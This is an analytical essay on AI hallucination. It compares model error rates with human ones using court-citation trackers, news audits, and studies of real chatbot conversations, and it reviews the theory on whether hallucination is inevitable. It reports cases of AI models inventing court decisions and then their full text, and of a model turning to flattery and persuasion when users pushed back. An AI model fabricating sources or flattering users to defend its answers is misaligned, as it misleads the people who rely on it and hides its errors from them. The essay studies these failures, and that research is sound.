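| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Discharge summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | Errors per summary, including omissions | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Discharge summaries | GPT-4o | Summaries that at least one reviewer did not trust | 14.7% | 4.5% |
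| Palm and colleagues | Notes from recorded visits | Suki's scribe | Notes with a hallucination | 31% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Advice on difficult cases | Many frontier models | Combined score for appropriate and complete advice | Higher for many models | Lower, even with AI help |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of medical articles | GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek | Odds of a broad conclusion, relative to people | 4.85 | 1 |
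| Skarlinski and colleagues | Questions about scientific papers | PaperQA2 | Wrong, share of given answers | 15% | 26% |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Articles about genes | WikiCrow | Statements whose citation does not support them | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Vals AI, figures from Alexi | Legal research | Alexi | Answers that were not fully correct | 20% | 29% |

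## Errors in everyday use, and how they differ from human errors

Most chatbot users never have an expert check the answers they get. People learn of mistakes when one embarrasses somebody, or when researchers collect and check the kind of answers ordinary users get. Most of the evidence of these mistakes comes from courts and broadcasters.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Each entry is a decision, so a filing with ten invented citations counts once. The court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).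 The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at 712 decisions in late December 2025, and it more than tripled in the next eleven months. But the quarterly figures have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

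Some of that fall probably reflects decisions that Charlotin has not found yet. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 decisions from earlier years, yet the list held only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, as they seem to, he found more than 200 of the older decisions after 2025 ended, and he will presumably find more from the summer of 2026 too. A separate Canadian tracker shows no decline, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

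Charlotin's list reveals little about frontier models in particular. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the lawyers' entries, 466 name no tool. Old free chatbots may have produced many of these citations, and there is no way to tell how many.

The count of 2,334 cases isn't an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

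The list also leaves out errors that no judge noticed, and there are probably many of them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they look up documents before answering. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work. If such tools err anywhere near that often, the decisions on Charlotin's list can cover only a small fraction of the errors, and the rest must be either caught by lawyers or missed entirely.

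Charlotin doesn't collect false citations that lawyers produced without AI, so his list can't show how often lawyers cited non-existent cases before they had chatbots. This is its worst gap for a comparison with people. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026, and 64% of those involve people without a lawyer. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that such figures don't establish which group makes more errors.

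### Answers about the news

News auditors can calculate an error rate because they check every answer they collect. One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers to 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

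The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user, which covers much more than hallucination. Sourcing was the biggest problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a link to an article that did not support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers. The other three assistants had a significant issue of any kind in about 34% of their answers.

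The figure for accuracy problems, which are closer to what Amodei was talking about, is 20%. That is still too broad, because EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) counts outdated information as well as hallucinated details. For example, Copilot told a Canadian broadcaster that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden joined in 2024.

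The 45% is not directly comparable with the 48% of American newspaper stories in which sources found a factual error, because the two figures measure different things. The newspapers' sources reported misspellings and other small slips, while the journalists who marked the assistants' answers counted only serious problems but included missing context and bad links. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. And they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which gives an assistant more chances to attribute something wrongly.

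The BBC had run an earlier round of its own, which allows a fairer comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer systems, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports from six regional services. The questions were about details such as an exact figure or a named source. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the chatbots other than GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, got 5% to 8% of questions wrong in five of the services and about 16% wrong in the Hindi service.

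Most of the errors began with the search. In 39% of them the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a different source on the same topic and answered from that. When a chatbot did find the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues marked this wrong, as the test required, but the chatbot did not invent the figure, and a reader might call it a disagreement between two sources.

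The rates of 5% to 8% are partly due to the multiple-choice format, which rules out most ways of being wrong. When the researchers had the chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower. On the other hand, the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it, so some had to answer questions about articles they couldn't read.

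Nobody put these questions to people. Someone who hadn't followed the news that day would do badly from memory but would get nearly everything right with the right article open. The more interesting comparison would be with people given a search engine and a minute or two per question.

### Conversations that people really had

Measuring an everyday error rate would require a random sample of real conversations, and AuthenHallu is the closest thing to one. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built it from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They kept short English ones, dropped requests for stories or computer code, sorted the rest by topic and picked 400 typical examples, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators read all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251, or 31.4%.

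That figure is too broad and too old to test Amodei's claim. Ren and colleagues also counted answers that ignored the question or contradicted themselves. Only 157 answers, just under 20%, conflicted with known facts. The conversations date from April to August 2023, so all 25 models in the sample are at least three years old and none is a frontier model today. The rate was highest for maths and dates, at 60% each, and developers have since trained models heavily on maths problems.

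The annotators also disagreed fairly often about what was a hallucination. Their agreement score was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a sample of current conversations, marked in the same way, wouldn't allow a comparison with humans, because the users' messages are short and mostly requests.

### References from before and after ChatGPT

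References can supply the missing human baseline, because we can check whether each one leads to a real publication, and a huge number of papers appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Almost any untraceable reference in those papers is a human error, such as a badly garbled title. The share of untraceable references in them is therefore a human error rate for the same work, and the rise since then is a rough measure of how many more chatbots have added.

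The review that CIDRAP reported found that the rate of fake references in biomedical papers is rising, as one would expect if authors paste in chatbot output without checking it. But the published rate also depends on authors, reviewers and editors. It is lower than the chatbots' own rate because careful authors delete fake references before publication.

Researchers may eventually be able to estimate how often AI-written text in court contains hallucinations as well. Stanford HAI has announced research that uses documented hallucination cases to calibrate AI detectors, then tracks the spread of AI-written text in four American state courts. The announcement's title calls proving AI use "another matter".

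### Whether models err in more surprising ways

Amodei also granted that models hallucinate "in more surprising ways". Decent evidence supports this, though some of the differences are smaller than they look.

The clearest difference from human errors is how complete an AI's invention can be. When the opposing side and the court in *Mata v. Avianca* questioned the cases ChatGPT had invented, the lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more bogus citations. A person who misremembers a case may well insist that it exists, but can't normally produce the full text of the judgment on request. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that legal citations are easy for AI to imitate because their format never changes, and that no lawyer knows every past case, so a fake can only be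 found by looking it up.

The assistants in the EBU and BBC study rarely signaled doubt by declining to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. In conversation, people usually hint at doubt with a pause or an "I think", though a newspaper's errors look like the rest of its text, and someone with a false memory sounds sincere because they believe it. A chatbot's prose is equally smooth whether or not its facts are right, and it can fool even people who should know better. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a reporter on AI who lost his job for publishing quotes that AI had made up.

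Models also fail at things that seem easy for them. In one AuthenHallu conversation, a 2023 model set up the right equation for a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, then simplified it incorrectly. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died. The article it cited named his successor, so anyone who had read it would have known the right answer.

Suzgun and colleagues found a more systematic example by slipping one false detail into questions about American and Canadian news. The four frontier models they tested scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but with a false premise, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. People fall for false premises too. Someone asked quickly how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark may well say two, although the ark was Noah's. But people seldom notice the mistake and then answer as if they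 hadn't, whereas Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly.

AI errors resemble human errors in some ways. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants did worst on complicated, fast-moving stories such as the trade war and best on simple facts, much as people would. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with a surprisingly high 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from.

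Another difference is scale. One reporter's mistake reaches the readers of one newspaper, while a gap in a popular model's knowledge affects everyone who asks about that subject, though they won't all get the same wrong answer. All six chatbots in the 2026 audit did worst in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker could not have avoided the problem by switching to another of the six. When their searches failed, the chatbots tended to fall back on English sources.

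Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and trusting the majority. If three checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, a majority of them will miss about 22%. If they all miss the same errors, the majority still misses 30%. Ren and colleagues tried this with groups of three and five models looking for hallucinations in AuthenHallu. No group did better than the best single model, and the researchers concluded that the models tend to make the same mistakes. These models were fairly small, so frontier models may differ more from one another. Repeated errors do have one advantage over human errors, which is that a developer can fix them for every user at once.

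It is less clear that models defend their errors more stubbornly than people do. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answers. The harder they pushed, the more the model's replies relied on flattery and other persuasive techniques. But the consultants may sometimes have been mistaken in believing that the answers they challenged were wrong. Axios also notes the opposite habit, familiar to most users, in which a chatbot agrees at once that it was wrong and then makes another error. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a clerk found made-up quotes in a lawyer's draft and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, but the judge still found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented.

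People do not always admit their errors when challenged. The lawyers in *Mata* stood by the fake cases, and the judge fined them for acting in bad faith as well as for the original mistake. Newspaper reporters have often insisted that disputed stories were accurate. The practical difference may be that a listener can usually learn something from a person's reaction to a challenge. If a chatbot gives way with the same apology whether the objection is correct or mistaken, the user cannot tell from its response who was right.

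Finally, a model can't be held accountable for its output, so a person is. In court, that is nearly always whoever signed the document. The Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. Judges can face consequences too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an American appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in October 2026, after a clerk's use of AI left a non-existent decision and statements by fictitious people in one of his orders. But a court may excuse a mistake that came from relying on a respected source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, also on Charlotin's list, a lawyer cited a non-existent case after relying on Bloomberg Law, a research service. The court considered this an honest mistake and declined to punish it.

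Penalties give lawyers a reason to check their next filing, but the model will keep making the same kind of error for other users until its developer changes it. With news, people can blame the outlet for the AI's mistake. In a BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

### When a lower error rate does more damage

These differences matter to Amodei's comparison because an error does less harm if readers catch it. In an invented example, a person makes 5 errors per 100 statements, and readers catch 60% of them. A model makes only 3, but its errors are harder to spot and readers catch 20%. The number of errors left standing is the number made multiplied by the share that readers miss:

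- Person: 5 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.0
- Model: 3 × (1 − 0.20) = 2.4

The model hallucinates less than humans do, as Amodei suspects, but it leaves readers with 20% more uncorrected errors. If the errors are equally serious, the model does more harm. Readers would have to catch a third of the model's errors, instead of a fifth, for the two totals to be equal.

Checking tools can greatly increase the share of errors that readers catch, at least for some kinds of error. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organization, that compare AI's legal work with real court records. Suppose half of the model's 3 errors are invented cases and a tool catches 90% of those, while readers still catch 20% of the rest. That leaves 0.15 invented cases and 1.2 other errors, for a total of 1.35, well below the person's 2.0. Running the person's text through the same tool would help less if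 people seldom invent whole cases.

A tool that confirms a case exists won't detect that a lawyer's brief misdescribes it. On HalluHard, misdescribing a real source is much more common than inventing one when models can search the web. Someone has to read the case to catch that error, and as Axios points out, checking can take up the time AI was supposed to save.

People may check AI even less as models improve. According to the EBU and BBC, just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. In the example, if readers stopped checking the model, all 3 of its errors would go uncorrected. But once the model makes fewer than 2 errors per 100 statements, it leaves fewer uncorrected than the person does, even if nobody checks it.

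## Whether mathematics makes hallucination unavoidable

Several mathematical papers argue that no language model can avoid hallucinating entirely. This is trivially true in the most literal sense, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability and so always has some chance of producing a false one. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make this point and add that hallucinations will be rare if that chance is small. The more serious arguments are that errors must be frequent, that no design can avoid them, or that they must accumulate as answers get longer.

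### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Software that suggests words on a phone should treat such a sentence as fairly likely, because people write many like it. But a program that makes up such sentences will almost always write false ones. The probabilities that help a model predict text can therefore make it unreliable when it generates text.

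Kalai and Vempala estimate how often this must happen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she recorded only once. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, if 5% of the facts in a training text, counting repeats, appear exactly once, then about 5% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be absent from the training text. If a model imitates the text well, about 5% of its own statements will also be claims that are absent from the training text. Its training doesn't show which of these claims are true, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

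*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also connected the result to the simpler problem of judging whether a given text is valid. Its main theorem shows that a model must generate errors if its probabilities poorly distinguish valid texts from errors.

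The proof starts with a set of plausible texts, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). The training text contains only valid ones, and p(x) is the probability of text x there. The trained model gives the same text a probability q(x). The model then takes a yes-or-no test in which half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Its probabilities supply the answers. A text counts as "valid" if q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise counts as an error. Theorem 1 states:

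- err ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, M is the share of test items it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors when it generates text. It can give an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it with more than twice that probability. The model can also give valid texts probabilities below the threshold. A calibrated model gives all the texts below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and none gets more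 than 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability and errors account for the rest.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 statements, one for each date, a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every valid test item and M is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

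For a large collection of such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate (s), the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%:

- err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives 20% minus 0.5% minus 1.5%, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the last correction alone would be 90 percentage points, so the formula would give no useful bound. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated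 model whose error rate is barely higher.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and eight celebrities' birthdays ten times each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100, though 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by mentions, as if users asked about people as often as the training text mentions them. A user who asks mainly about obscure people will see more errors than the formula suggests.

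Many hallucinations fall outside this result. Country capitals appear many times in any large text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. They also see none for errors on references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places because authors and publishers advertise them. Models still invent references, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which better engineering could fix.

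Miscounting letters is another error that better models can avoid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered 2 or 3 each time. It handles text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

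### Why the bound does not cover models that abstain

The bound on one-off facts includes the term δ, so it restricts only models that are close to calibrated. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. Post-training has other aims and can move a model away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

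In the birthday example, a model could answer "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it had never seen. Its error rate would be close to zero, and the inequality would still hold because δ would rise to about 18%. The model would be miscalibrated only in the sense that it answers "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in the training text. Its answers could still be right 90% of the time when it gives them with 90% confidence, which is what most people would mean by good calibration.

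In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up or compute, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI also concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, but concedes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered. OpenAI has a commercial interest in calling the problem fixable, but the counterexample is simple enough for anyone to check.

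The counterexample doesn't show that a useful chatbot can do the same. A database either has an entry or it doesn't, but a neural network has no list of what it knows, so it has to estimate its own reliability and may do so badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a frontier model can do much better without becoming useless, since only about 7% of the answers it gave on AA-Omniscience were wrong. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because most benchmarks reward guessing.

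The same mathematics would apply to a person who tried to imitate the statistics of gossip. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. So the bound concerns a system's goal and has little to do with its intelligence.

### A truth built to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim that does not depend on calibration or training. They treat a language model as any computer program that always finishes and gives an output, and the truth as a function, f, that a computer could calculate and that gives the one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its answer to at least one question differs from f's.

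Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small version needs only three models and three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Constructed truth | No | Yes | No |

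The last row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal. It contradicts A on the first question, B on the second and C on the third, so each model gets at least one question wrong. The same method works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. To find the true answer to question 500, a computer runs model 500 on it and gives a different answer. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model, so more training data doesn't help. The list can include every program whose running time is limited to some fixed power of the length of its input. According to Xu and colleagues, that covers all existing language models.

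The proof then extends the result from one error to infinitely many. The correct answer to each question is now defined to differ from the answers of all models up to that place in the list, so the correct answer to question 500 differs from those of the first 500 models. This is possible when questions have many possible answers. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own place in the list onwards, so the first model is wrong on every question.

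The constructed truth is artificial because the proof defines it to contradict the models' answers. If model 1 answers that Paris is the capital of France, the capital has to be some other city in the constructed truth. For every list of models, there is a possible truth under which they all hallucinate, but it does not follow that they all hallucinate under the actual truth. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is the weakest step in their argument, because real-world facts aren't chosen to contradict a particular program.

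But they also prove that if the possible truths themselves belong to a list that a program can generate, some model can learn any one of them from a finite number of examples and then make no errors. They accept that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. Most chatbots people use today have search.

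Xu and colleagues identify real problems that no computer can solve quickly or, in some cases, at all. But a model that can't solve a problem can decline to answer instead of stating something false. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is wrong whenever f gives a different answer, although they say elsewhere that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

Their experiments don't show that models have reached a mathematical limit. They asked several models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, without writing a script. The two versions of GPT-4 could list all 64 strings of six letters, but not all 128 strings of seven. The time this task needs grows exponentially with the length of the strings, so any program will run out of time if the strings are long enough. But a few lines of code can list 128 strings in an instant, so GPT-4 must have failed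 for some other reason.

### How infinitely many errors can be negligible

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version. But they argue that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than how likely anyone is to ask one of them.

An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the chance that it answers a user's next question wrongly is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

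Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can bring this probability as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever questions people ask. There must be enough training data, it must contain acceptable answers, and its questions must follow the same distribution as the users' questions. The method in the proof, which is nothing like a modern language model, memorizes every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, few questions will be new to it, because it will have seen nearly all the short ones and very long ones are rare.

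The amount of training data needed can be impossibly large. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10^28 strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires nearly all the short strings to appear in training. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language or the truth. Real models in effect make such assumptions when they learn patterns and apply them to new questions. But patterns don't help with arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

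The reply therefore doesn't show how to build a reliable model, and Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that it does. It shows that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations people encounter. If a chatbot gets a court case wrong, the cause is its data, training or design.

The diagonal argument also doesn't distinguish models from people. Xu and colleagues don't apply it to humans, but their proof relies on only one property of language models, which is that they are computable. If a computer could in principle simulate how a person answers questions, the same construction would produce a truth that this person gets wrong. Some philosophers deny that human thought is computable, but that claim needs a separate argument, and people make errors either way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the diagonal argument, describes hallucination as inevitable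 for "any learning system operating over open-ended domains".

A related paper, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), illustrates the argument with a request that is even less specific to machines: "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." No model or person can comply with it.

### Valid text against breadth

Another branch of theory studies whether a program can learn to produce only valid text from valid examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found that it can, even under hard conditions. They set up a game between an algorithm and an adversary, with a numbered and possibly infinite list of languages, each defined as a set of valid texts. The adversary secretly chooses one language and reveals its texts one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new text from the same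 language. It wins if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

Nobody tells the algorithm when it is wrong. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that under these rules it is usually impossible to work out which language the adversary chose. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm wins the game for every numbered list of languages, because it can produce valid text without knowing exactly which texts are valid.

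In a simplified version, the candidate sets are all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. The adversary has chosen the multiples of 4 and has so far revealed 8, 16 and 40, which fit all four candidates. The algorithm draws from the narrowest set, the multiples of 8, and produces 24, which is valid because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4. If the adversary then reveals 12, the algorithm discards the multiples of 8 and draws from the multiples of 4.

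*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the full method, which keeps a chain of candidates that fit every example so far, each inside the one before. In round n, the method draws from the innermost candidate among the first n on the list. After enough rounds, the chain includes the secret language, and any candidate further in is part of that language, so drawing from it is safe. The number of rounds this takes depends on the language and the order of the examples, according to *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), so the theorem doesn't guarantee valid output by any particular round.

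This caution makes the algorithm miss valid texts. As long as the algorithm in the example draws from the multiples of 8, it never produces 20, which is also valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this loss is sometimes permanent. If the examples aren't enough to eventually identify the right language on the list, every algorithm in a large class must either keep making errors or leave out some valid texts. When these omissions leave a model with a narrow range of output, researchers call it mode collapse. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results.

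Later papers show that the trade-off is milder when complete coverage isn't required. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that an algorithm can avoid errors in the long run and still cover a positive fraction of the valid texts. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) finds the largest fraction an algorithm can guarantee against the worst possible adversary, which is one half if the adversary eventually reveals every valid text.

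*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any chosen rate of hallucination, there is a collection of languages for which that is the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. If that rate is above zero, the collection must be too large to put in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors on any collection that can be listed this way. Nobody has shown that factual statements in English behave like one of these larger collections.

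All of these results count an output as valid if it belongs to a given set, which is only a rough stand-in for truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes the same feature in Kalai and Vempala's framework, where a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even if that statement were a correct new scientific discovery.

The same trade-off appeared in the tests of recall, where caution led models to withhold some right answers. People face it too, and nobody expects a knowledgeable person to be able to state every truth. A system could therefore match people across most intellectual work without the complete coverage that the strictest theorems rule out.

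### Errors that compound word by word

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has made a much shorter argument. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports his 2023 version, in which an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n if each token has a probability e of being wrong. With a 1% error rate, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. By this argument, a model would almost never get a long answer right.

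The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is the same at every step, and that mistakes are never corrected later. It also assumes that every token can make the answer wrong. In ordinary prose, many words could be replaced without making anything false, so the number of steps that matter is usually much smaller than the number of tokens.

Independence is a good approximation in some tasks. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on assessments of clinical trials, including ten questions per trial that depend on answers to earlier ones. The table compares the predictions of LeCun's formula with how often each model handled all ten consistently.

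| Model | Consistent, per question | All ten, predicted | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 89.4% | 89.0% |

The predictions are close, especially for the strongest model, so compounding is real. But the table also shows that the problem shrinks quickly as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 18 percentage points more consistent than Qwen3 on single questions and about 80 points more on all ten.

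In other tasks, errors clearly depend on one another. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined the last digit of arithmetic answers, which a model can work out without knowing the other digits. Mistral-7B still got the last digit right more often when the preceding digits were correct than when they were wrong. Such dependence makes errors cluster, so more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

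It can also make matters worse if an early mistake raises the average error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which earlier errors stay in the text and make later ones more likely. The error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without earlier errors and c is the strength of their effect. If q and c were both 1%, the rate would rise from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. These values are illustrative, because the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

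The assumption that errors are never corrected matters most. In its proof that output gets worse with length, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable for a false date in a finished answer, but much less so for a reasoning model's working, where the model can identify a mistake and try again before it answers. A model can also run its code and fix it if it fails. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that errors only accumulate.

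If the model in the earlier 100-step example caught nine errors in ten, as the person did, it would finish correctly about 90% of the time instead of 37%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes correcting errors by running each step several times and taking the majority answer. If three independent runs are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time.

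Like asking several models, this works only if the errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* reports that errors from gaps in knowledge tend to be similar across repeated answers, while slips in reasoning vary more, so voting helps with reasoning but not with recalling facts. Compounding errors are therefore easier to fix in a long calculation than in a long list of obscure facts, where hallucination is the bigger concern.

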